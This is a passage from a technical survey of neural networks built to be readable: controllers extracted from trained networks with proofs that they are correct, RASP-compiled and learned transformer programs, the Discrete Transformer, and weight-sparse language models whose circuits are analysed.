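On the 50-state machine, a factored network with 1,024 terms was perfect at the training lengths but scored 0.78 at length 500. A tighter constraint does not always make a suitable solution easier to find. Freely learned 2×2 blocks solved addition at every modulus, while the more constrained rotation networks often failed.

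On the random machines, Mamba with two layers scored 0.00 with two states but 1.00 with three and 0.96 with five. It probably succeeded on the larger machines because different states of a random machine often lead to the same next state. In the six-state example that Ebrahimi and Memisevic print, one input symbol does this to four of the six states. After a few such symbols, the current state depends only on recent input, so a network can succeed without tracking the whole sequence. In modular addition, different states always lead to different next states when given the same input, and Mamba failed on that task at every modulus.

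Transformers scored at most 0.03 on addition at length 500. They used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which by default learns a separate vector for each position in the text. Training on short sequences never adjusts the vectors for later positions, so their low scores are weak evidence about transformers that represent position differently.

Despite its large number of weights, the full multiplicative network was no less data-efficient than the LSTM when trained on sets of fixed size. Ebrahimi and Memisevic did not look for an automaton inside the trained networks, so their figures measure capability but don't show whether the learned matrices were readable.

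### Learning arithmetic from an expert's moves

A finite automaton can't multiply numbers of unlimited length because it has nowhere to keep the intermediate results. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, provide this storage by placing a small multiplicative network on an unbounded grid of cells, like squared paper. At each step, the network reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves one cell or stops.

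Each symbol has its own three matrices. The first, A(x), multiplies the hidden state to update it, with no sigmoid or other nonlinearity. The other two convert the previous hidden state into scores for each symbol the controller could write and each move it could make, and the controller picks the highest-scoring symbol and move. With k symbols, d hidden units and r possible moves, this requires kd(k + d + r) + d weights.

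For each task, Papazov and colleagues hand-wrote an expert controller that follows the schoolbook method. They recorded what the expert read, wrote and did at every step, but withheld its internal state from the network. In binary addition, for example, the expert erases the last digit of the second number, moves left to a marker below the matching digit of the first number, and adds the erased digit there. While the expert crosses the blank cells in between, its visible actions are the same whether the digit is 0 or 1, so the network must learn on its own to remember the digit.

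The network learned to predict the expert's next action from small sets of these traces. To pass, it had to match every write and move on ten random pairs of numbers at the longest length tested. It also had to pass on all pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 999 and 111, because an earlier design had done well on random inputs but failed on regular ones.

| Task | States in the expert | Weights | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Test cap | Training settings that reached the cap |
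|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The successful decimal networks matched all 50,070,010 steps the expert takes to add two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s. All nine settings for binary addition passed the random pairs at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits.

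The most general task was to learn an interpreter for Turing machines. A Turing machine is a finite controller that reads and writes on an unlimited tape, and for any computation a computer can carry out, some Turing machine can do the same. The grid holds a machine's transition table and its input. The interpreter finds the row for the machine's current state and symbol, performs the action written there, and looks up the next state. Three movable bookmarks let it jump between the table and the tape.

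With 9 symbols, 15 hidden units and 8 moves, the interpreter has 4,335 weights. It learned from 75 traces of five programs on inputs of up to five symbols. It then ran those five programs and five new ones, including reversing and copying a string, without error on the sampled inputs of 500 symbols. The longest run took more than 15 million steps. Because the program is stored on the grid, the same weights can run a new program without further training.

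### Two ways to extract the controller

In one extraction method, Papazov and colleagues let the trained network run on its own and record the hidden state at each step. They link any two hidden states within a chosen distance and treat each linked group as one state of the extracted controller. If the same state and symbol lead to two different groups, they merge those groups. If the same state and symbol produce two different actions, the distance was too large, so they halve it and start again. They then use a standard procedure to merge states that behave identically.

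Wang and colleagues' method keeps only the most frequent transitions. This method accounts for every recorded transition, so the resulting controller has perfect fidelity on the recorded runs. The controller has no rule for combinations of state and symbol that did not occur in those runs.

The other method requires a different version of the network, in which each column of each matrix is a set of probabilities, so a column of A(x) gives the probability of each next state. After ordinary training, Papazov and colleagues continue for 5,000 updates with an added penalty on uncertain columns, equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A column of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.46, and a column of 1, 0 and 0 has none. They raise the penalty's weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, which pushes every column close to a single 1 and the rest 0s. Taking the largest entry of each column then gives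 the rules directly.

| Task | States in the expert | States after clustering | States after sharpening | Checks in the equivalence proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 | 50 and 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 | 130 and 201 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | none extracted | 266 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | none extracted | 1,509 |
| Turing-machine interpreter | 15 | 44 | 28 | 160 and 162 |

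The extracted controllers are larger than the experts because the networks learned to organize the work differently. For example, the binary-addition expert uses one state to scan the whole first number, while the controller extracted by clustering uses one state for the first digit and another for the rest. A person can follow a table of 22 states. The decimal-multiplication controller is just as complete but harder to follow, with 195 states and 1,282 transitions before the final merging step.

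The version with probabilities makes rules easier to read than the ordinary multiplicative network does, but it is harder to train. On decimal addition and multiplication, it could not fit even very small training sets because the probabilities became extreme early and learning stalled. On the Turing-machine interpreter, it reached the cap on all ten programs in two of nine settings, while the ordinary network did so in all three of its longer training runs.

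### Proofs of equivalence

Each of the eight extracted controllers has a proof that it takes the same actions as the expert on every valid input. Five of the controllers were extracted by clustering and three by sharpening. The two proofs for the Turing-machine interpreter imply that those two controllers correctly simulate every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input.

The proofs divide the expert's work into phases, such as scanning for the plus sign or passing on a carry, and match each phase to one or more states of the extracted controller. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, they check that both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states. If the controllers match at the start and every step preserves the match, they agree for as long as they run. The rest of the argument shows that the phases cover all valid inputs. OpenAI's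 GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program confirms the individual checks.

Testing could not have given the same assurance. A finite test is enough to compare two ordinary automata that read strings, because if one has p states and the other has q, and they disagree at all, they disagree on some string shorter than p + q. Papazov and colleagues prove that no such limit can be computed in general for controllers that can write on an unbounded grid.

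No algorithm can take any two controllers and return a length L such that agreement on all inputs up to L guarantees agreement on every input. For any Turing machine and starting tape, one can build two controllers that simulate the machine for n steps, where n is the length of their input, and take identical actions while doing so. They finish with different actions if the machine has halted by then and with the same action otherwise, so they agree on every input exactly when the machine never halts. If the algorithm existed, testing the two controllers on all inputs up to L would show whether the machine ever halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all machines.

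Papazov and colleagues also constructed incorrect controllers for binary addition, with 14 states, and binary multiplication, with 38. These stop too early on long inputs but match the expert on every input within the training lengths, so even a complete set of short examples could not have ruled them out. The larger networks with probabilities had enough hidden units to represent these incorrect solutions, yet five of six such settings on each task reached the cap. Gradient training seems to favor the general rule here, but the reason is unexplained.

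### From the extracted controller to the network

The proofs apply to the extracted controllers. Extending them to the networks requires assumptions that Papazov and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove.

Clustering relies on the assumption that no further run of the network would add a state or transition to the extracted graph. The evidence is that the graph stopped changing as more runs were added. The interpreter's graph settled at run 23 of 100. The graph for decimal multiplication was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000, so only the last 130 or so runs support the assumption.

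Sharpening requires the hidden state to stay close to a single 1 and the rest 0s on every input, for any number of steps. The permitted deviation depends on the margin by which the correct action outscores the next best one, minus an allowance for rounding. Nearly perfect columns don't guarantee that the state stays within this limit. In the sharpened arithmetic networks, each column gave its top entry a probability above 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If every step moved the full 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the correct state's probability to other states and none of it returned, the correct state would keep only about 0.25% of the probability after 50 million steps. Some may well return when different states lead to the same next state, but that would need a separate proof.

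A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the extracted controller instead of the network. This loses no capability on these tasks, because the controller is provably correct on inputs of every length.

### Ordinary recurrent networks reached the same lengths

Papazov and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network and a GRU on the binary tasks, with the same numbers of traces. Both reached 5,000 digits in addition and 1,000 in multiplication, so the multiplicative update was not necessary to reach these lengths. The simple network had more weights than the multiplicative one for addition (1,513 against 891) and slightly fewer for multiplication. On addition, the simple network passed the full test at the first checkpoint, after 100,000 updates, while the multiplicative network took 400,000 and the GRU 900,000. The runs differed in network size, random seed and learning rate,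 so the results cannot be used to rank the architectures.

In this comparison, the multiplicative network offers a simpler way to extract the rules, but even that advantage is untested here, because all eight proofs concern multiplicative controllers. The Tomita experiments suggest that extraction from a simple network or a GRU would be less reliable. But those experiments used a different clustering method, and nobody has compared all three architectures using the method of Papazov and colleagues.

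The kind of supervision probably mattered more than the kind of network. The 2015 Neural GPU learned binary multiplication from about 200,000 question-answer pairs, without seeing any steps. It made no errors on random 2,000-bit numbers but failed on some highly regular inputs. The 100 traces for binary multiplication contain far more information per example, since each one records every action. But traces alone may not be enough. Papazov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hou and colleagues, who trained transformers on Turing-machine traces that included even the machine's internal states. Those transformers doubled the length of the longer number they could multiply, going from 50-digit by 3-digit to 100-digit by 3-digit multiplication with 97% accuracy.

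Traces of this kind exist only for tasks that already have a working procedure. Papazov and colleagues had to write each algorithm before a network could learn it, and their proofs compare the extracted rules with that algorithm. A task that nobody can program would have no expert to record and no known algorithm for proving the rules correct.

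## Experiments with transformers that can be read as programs

Researchers can compile a known algorithm into a transformer instead of training a network to learn it. They can also train program-like transformers and translate them into code afterwards. Both approaches build largely on RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021.

### A short RASP program

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in its input. Attention layers copy or average information across positions, and feed-forward layers transform the numbers at each position separately. RASP has an operation to match each kind of layer. The following program computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

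```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Here `tokens` is the sequence of input symbols and `indices` is the sequence of their positions. The first line marks every x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the marks over the selected positions. The program works as follows on the input "xacx".

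| Symbol | `is_x` | Marks to average | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

A feed-forward layer can carry out the first line. The other two lines need one attention head, a unit of an attention layer with its own pattern of positions to read.

### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler for RASP. The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. A numerical variable takes one dimension, while a categorical variable takes one per possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest.

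Next, the compiler turns each position-by-position operation into a feed-forward block and each `select` and `aggregate` pair into an attention head. It places every block in a later layer than the blocks it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices. Ordinary attention never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which leaves the unselected positions with almost no weight.

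Sorting a list of different numbers takes two attention heads. The first counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The second moves the number there. Attention computes averages and cannot count directly, so the first head also attends to a marker at the start of the input. The marker has the value 1 and everything else has 0. If the head selects w numbers, the average is 1/(1 + w), and a feed-forward layer recovers w from it.

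*ALTA* (Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that compiles programs into transformers. These transformers can use the same weights in every layer, and the number of layers can depend on the input, which allows programs to have loops. For example, a program that handles one digit per pass can run once for each digit of a number without any additional weights.

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compile a different kind of language. Its rules check whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, write new values into other variables. A transformer using such rules can work out a pattern from one example, such as how to turn a passive sentence into a logical formula, and apply it to new words. Smolensky and colleagues show that their framework can simulate any Turing machine.

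### What a compiled transformer costs

A compiled transformer needs no training, and its source code fully describes what it computes. However, it requires more width, depth and running time than a trained one.

The three-line program above compiles to a residual stream with 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and only two hold the variables the program computes. Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses them. Conditions on several variables use especially many dimensions. To select positions where two separate conditions both hold, a programmer has to create variables whose values are pairs, and pairing two variables that have 50 values each takes 2,500 dimensions.

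The model's depth must be at least the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. Tracr sometimes assigns more layers than necessary. The three-line program needs only one feed-forward layer and one attention layer. Because Tracr's layers come in a fixed order that starts with attention, the compiled model has four layers, two of which do nothing.

Running the program as ordinary code would usually take less computation. A loop can compute the fraction of x's in a string of 1,000 symbols by updating a count 1,000 times, while an attention head that compares every position with every other makes about a million comparisons.

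The largest loss is that a compiled transformer can do only what its programmer wrote. This is true even of a framework that can simulate any Turing machine, because someone still has to write the program. Neither Tracr nor ALTA can represent a probability distribution over possible next words, which is what a language model outputs. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

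### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to remove some of the wasted width. They trained one matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all other weights fixed. The training objective penalized differences from the original model in the final output and in every layer's output.

The model for the three-line program worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the important variables mostly kept separate dimensions, while the symbols a, b and c, which the program never needs to tell apart, disappeared. Compression put the positions in overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

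The compressed sorting model was nearly 100% accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original model used a separate dimension for each possible place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a single number. The source code therefore still matches the compressed model's final outputs almost perfectly, but it no longer accurately describes the intermediate steps.

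Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, produced variants of compiled models under the stricter constraint that every variant keep the original program. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. For each program, they generated 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. A network can therefore differ somewhat from its compiled form and still follow the same program, with a few errors.

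### Learning a program from examples

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, start from examples of a task and train a transformer that software can convert into Python. They impose three main constraints:

- Every variable has its own dimensions, as in Tracr. Each attention head or feed-forward unit reads a fixed choice of variables and writes one new variable.
- An attention head has a table that assigns one value to look for to each value at the current position. The head copies from the nearest position with a match. A second type of head counts matches.
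- A feed-forward unit reads two variables and acts as a lookup table. If each variable has k values, the table has k² entries.

These choices are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them directly, and the model uses weighted mixtures of the options during training. A setting called the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01, which concentrates each mixture on a single option. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable option for every choice and translate the resulting discrete network into a Python program that behaves exactly like it.

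They tested the method on seven small tasks, with inputs of at most 8 symbols, or 16 for the bracket tasks, and measured the share of individual output symbols that were correct. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) repeated the tests, added two tasks, and also measured how often the entire answer was correct. The table gives the best model for each task.

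| Task | Correct symbols, Friedman and colleagues | Correct symbols, Lee and colleagues | Correct complete answers, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Count occurrences of each symbol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
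| Check brackets, one kind | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check brackets, two kinds | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | not tested | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Add, with letters marking digit positions | not tested | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Standard transformers did better on most of the original seven tasks. The exceptions were the two counting tasks, probably because the constrained design has heads built for counting. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the maximum length and the vocabulary from 8 to 16, both kinds of model lost accuracy, but the constrained one lost far more. In the hardest case, it trailed the standard transformer by over 50 percentage points.

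### Results on language tasks

The loss of capability looks much smaller on language tasks. The models labeled the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences, and classified short texts. On the name-labeling task, the constrained model reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

| Task | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
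|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Topic of a news article | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

These experiments are weak tests of whether the constraint reduces capability. On three of the four classification tasks, a simple model that ignores word order comes within about two points of both transformers, so a better architecture could gain little. The standard transformers were also small and, apart from ready-made word vectors, trained from scratch on each task. A comparison with a pretrained language model might show a far larger loss of capability.

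### Why training misses the right program

For many of the tasks where training fails, Friedman and colleagues can write a correct program within the constraints. They studied this failure using string reversal at length 16. In one short solution, one attention head finds the end of the string, a feed-forward unit calculates which position to copy from, and a second head copies the symbol. Two-layer models trained from random settings got only 23–24% of symbols right.

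Friedman and colleagues then set some of the choices by hand and trained the rest. When they set both heads and the feed-forward unit's inputs, two of three runs reached 99.9% accuracy and the third reached 80.8%. When they left only the second head's choice of variables to training, accuracy was 14–20%; when they left only the feed-forward unit's inputs, it was 94–95%. The main difficulty therefore seems to be learning what the attention heads should read.

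Making the choices discrete can also destroy a good solution. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs on addition, the model answered 90.5% of problems correctly partway through training, while it was still using mixtures. The program extracted at that point was right only 14.2% of the time, even though it was scored slightly more leniently. By the end of training, the model's accuracy had fallen to 56.1%. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, all five runs with an improved training set exceeded 99.8% accuracy while using mixtures, but only one finished at 100%, and the worst fell to 32%.

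Some of the loss in capability comes from the constraints themselves. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for addition needs n + 2 layers for numbers of up to n digits, because carries have to pass from column to column. Their program for ranking symbols by frequency uses a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V is the number of different symbols. That is about 260,000 entries for N = 8 and V = 6, but more than 10^19 for N = V = 16. Smaller programs may exist.

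In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to narrow the gap between performance and interpretability. Their training method starts with softmax, which gives every option some weight, and gradually shifts to sparsemax, which can give weak options no weight. They also changed how the attention heads handle uncertainty and position. When Lee and colleagues implemented these changes, the models scored below the baseline.

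### Whether anyone can follow the code

The learned programs are far longer than hand-written ones. After automatic pruning, the best sorting program has 635 lines and the best program for one kind of bracket has 892, down from 9,975. The sorting programs contain many rules of thumb. For example, one attention head checks whether the input contains a 1 and, if so, makes a 1 more likely at the start of the output.

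Friedman and colleagues also tried letting an attention head look for several values at once, which makes a condition such as "less than" easier to express. Accuracy was similar, but the programs were harder to understand.

Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find a mistake that testing had missed. A program for counting occurrences was correct on every sampled test but returned 6 when the input was seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but the training data contained no example with the answer 7, so the output layer could not produce that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times. All five versions were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

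They had less success with the programs for ranking symbols by frequency, which have more than 2,000 lines. They could trace individual errors, such as a correct count that raised the score of a wrong answer, but they could not work out the overall algorithm.

### Supervising each step

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) make training easier by showing the network every step of an algorithm. Their network works on graphs and puts each node and edge in one of a finite set of states. It keeps numbers such as edge lengths separate from these states. An attention head selects one neighbor based on the states and uses the numbers only to break ties. A separate component can increase a number by 1, move it or add it to another. Because addition is built in, the network just has to learn which lengths to add when finding shortest paths.

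Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained a network on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested it on graphs with up to 1,600. It scored perfectly on all the tasks they covered, including finding shortest paths and searching a graph, and a single network could learn all of them. Because the network's states are finite, they could prove that the learned algorithms are correct on any graph. Earlier networks did poorly on graphs larger than those they had trained on, so the design improved capability on this test.

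Choosing exactly one neighbor is part of the reason. Suppose ordinary softmax attention gives the right neighbor a score 5 points higher than each of the others. With 16 neighbors, the right one gets about 91% of the weight. With 1,600, it gets only about 8%, because the small weights of the others add up.

This success depends on records of the algorithm's steps, as in Papazov and colleagues' work. During testing, the network was also given the number of steps to run.

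### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for formulas instead of long lookup tables. Every variable in the residual stream of their Discrete Transformer is a single number. Each attention head picks one position and copies a number from it unchanged. Small feed-forward units do all the arithmetic, each usually reading two numbers and outputting one. The final answer is a weighted sum of the variables.

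Training again starts with mixtures of choices. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, and Lai-Dang and colleagues' method shifts the choices from softmax to sparsemax. The network typically learns the task slightly before it settles on discrete choices.

To extract the program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a window. For each arithmetic unit, they record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the records. They then start from the final sum and substitute these results backwards until only the inputs remain. Unlike the exact translation of Friedman and colleagues, this method relies on fitting data, so the program could differ from the network on inputs that don't resemble the recorded ones.

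### Recovering the parity of two bits

One task is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. Call the current bit x and the previous bit y. In the extracted program, both attention heads copy y, and symbolic regression finds this formula for the one arithmetic unit that matters:

u = 3.57·(x − 0.41)·(y − 0.41) − 0.61

The final sum is −0.56u + 0.17x + 0.17y, after adding together the weights of the two copies of y. Multiplying out the formula for u gives

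u ≈ 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01

and substituting this into the final sum gives

output ≈ −2.00xy + 0.99x + 0.99y + 0.01

The small deviations come from rounding the printed coefficients to two decimals. The original code contains arbitrary numbers such as 0.41 and 3.57, so the rule is readable only after simplification. Software simplifies it to x + y − 2xy, which equals 0 when the bits are the same and 1 when they differ.

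### Where the Discrete Transformer fails

The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The exceptions were binary addition (0.99), checking brackets (0.98), dividing a binary number by 3 (0.67) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (0.02). On the last two, each program's typical error almost exactly matched its network's root-mean-square error in training. This suggests that the failures arose because the networks never learned these tasks, not because extraction lost the solutions.

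The benchmark favors the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules they could not express with their general symbolic operators, such as checking whether a string of bits is a palindrome. They compared the method with MIPS, which extracts programs from recurrent networks, but not with a standard transformer. Their experiments therefore show which tasks the design can learn, but not whether it is less capable than a standard one.

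Tasks that require a running state are also easier here than they sound. When the network computes the parity of a whole string, it receives its earlier outputs as part of its input, so it only has to combine the latest parity with the next bit, which is the two-bit problem again. Inputs and outputs each have ten numbers, so the next input is always nine places before the latest output. The printed programs for such tasks contain this distance and would need a different one for any other input length.

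Limiting each arithmetic unit to two inputs can make training fail even when a solution exists. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-layer network on the parity of the last three bits. One unit could compute the parity of two bits, and a unit in the next layer could combine the result with the third. The network still failed with two inputs per unit, with a typical error of 0.47, but the error was close to zero when each unit had three. Four inputs also worked but gave a less exact formula, because there were more possibilities to search.

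Extra capacity makes the programs longer, since several heads may copy the same number. In a network with four layers, each with four heads and four arithmetic units, a penalty on the output weights cut the program for two-bit parity from 85 lines to 42. Large networks also need slower training. When the task was to simulate a spring, lowering the temperature over 100 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 25 reduced the average squared error from 0.0037 to 0.0000004.

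Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up some expressive power for interpretability. Each attention head copies one number and each arithmetic unit combines only a few, so combining information from many positions takes several layers. Some computations may therefore need more layers for longer sequences. Relaxing the constraint helps in some cases. For the task of averaging all numbers so far, they let a head spread its attention over many positions, and they still extracted an accurate program after adding averaging to the list of patterns they test for.

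## Language models trained with sparse weights or sparse attention

The Discrete Transformer limits the operations a network can perform. Sparsity is a looser constraint, and researchers have applied it to models trained on ordinary text and code. A sparse model can still learn any kind of operation, but each computation must use few active neurons, few nonzero weights or few links between tokens.

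### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing only the function that computes their activations. According to the formula given by Barez and colleagues, this function, the softmax linear unit, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, which is the exponential of its input divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole layer. In a layer of two neurons with inputs 4 and 1, the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05. The ratio between the two neurons' values therefore rises from 4 at the input to about 80 at the output.

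*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that more neurons then responded to a single recognizable concept and that language-modeling performance did not suffer. This appeared to make the network more readable without reducing its capability, but the leakage described earlier could undo part of the gain when a later normalization step rescaled the layer's activations to a standard size. Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one part of a network may leave superposition in place elsewhere, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network.

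### Training with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI make the weights sparse throughout a transformer. After every training step, they keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the optimizer still updates it and its new value may be among the largest. Training starts with a dense model, in which every weight can be nonzero, and the share of nonzero weights falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

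Gao and colleagues also set about three quarters of the activations to zero where layers read and write. They keep one component dense, a table of each token's direct effect on the scores for the next token. The table is easy to interpret, and it stores common pairs of tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to.

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. The training data is Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, with 10 billion tokens of especially simple code and 25 billion of more typical code. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple code.

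Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, to measure how readable the models are. In one task, the model must choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers search for the smallest circuit that reaches a target task loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. The nodes are individual neurons, attention channels (single entries of the vectors an attention head uses), and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node has an on/off switch, and the researchers train the switches to minimize a combination of the task loss and the number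 of nodes kept. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training data.

The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data. Fixing every node outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance on the task, while fixing the circuit's own nodes in the same way severely reduced performance.

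Making a model sparser at a fixed total size shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. A larger model can therefore recover some of the lost capability, although the extra width takes more computation. More training data helps less, because it lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

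### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening token, a parenthesis combined with a quotation mark.

| Opening token | "Quote detector" neuron | "Quote type" neuron | Closing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive | `")` |
| `('` | positive | negative | `')` |

A later attention head copies this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies information, called the value, mainly from the positions that match best. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening token and copies the sign of its quote type. A positive sign favors a double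 quotation mark and a negative sign favors a single one.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model. The circuit uses only 9 of them, so the same components also take part in computations that this description leaves out. Treating the query as constant is also a slight simplification, because replacing it with a constant across the training data raises the loss by about 18% as much as removing it does. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

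### A circuit that predicted the model's mistakes

Another task is to decide whether to end a row of a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages the detections over all the tokens so far. A second head responds only when this average is high enough, and its output makes `]]` more likely.

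An average is an unreliable way to count. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket over 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with `]`, and that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would make it answer `]]`. The model made both mistakes. Longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

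These predictions are strong evidence that the circuit describes the model, because the long-list test used the complete model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. But the circuit would be hard to find without a task to guide the search. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues left 59 less important channels and neurons out of the circuit, and these have another 1,217 edges.

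The researchers interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. In the third circuit, two attention heads track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The first head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value, and the second later uses that name to look up the type.

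### Why weight sparsity takes so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. If loss falls with compute to the power of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration of the compute multiplier, then at equal compute a factor of 100 is equivalent to a 26% higher loss and a factor of 1,000 to a 41% higher loss.

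Much of the problem is hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its specialized matrix units but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The matrix units process whole blocks of numbers, and when nonzero weights are scattered, almost every entry in a block is zero. A chip designed for sparse models would still need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, so it would fit less computation into the same area.

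Training also takes extra computation and memory, because the optimizer computes updates for the zero weights to find out which should return, and stores running averages for them. Many neurons stop responding to anything during training, which wastes capacity. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce these inefficiencies, but that networks with scattered nonzero weights are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

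For these reasons, they do not expect to train frontier models this way. They aim to build a series of readable models, up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which might show researchers what to look for in larger models. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method may still be worthwhile because a weight of exactly zero guarantees that two parts of a model do not interact directly. A dense model has many small connections that may play no useful role but still complicate any explanation.

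### Bridges to an existing dense model

A sparse model might also help explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues use bridges to train the two models' activations to correspond. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back. Training penalizes inaccurate translations. It also runs hybrid models that switch partway through from dense to sparse layers, or the reverse, and penalizes any difference between their output and the dense model's.

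Gao and colleagues gave four-layer models a prompt containing a double-quoted string. They set the quote-type channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

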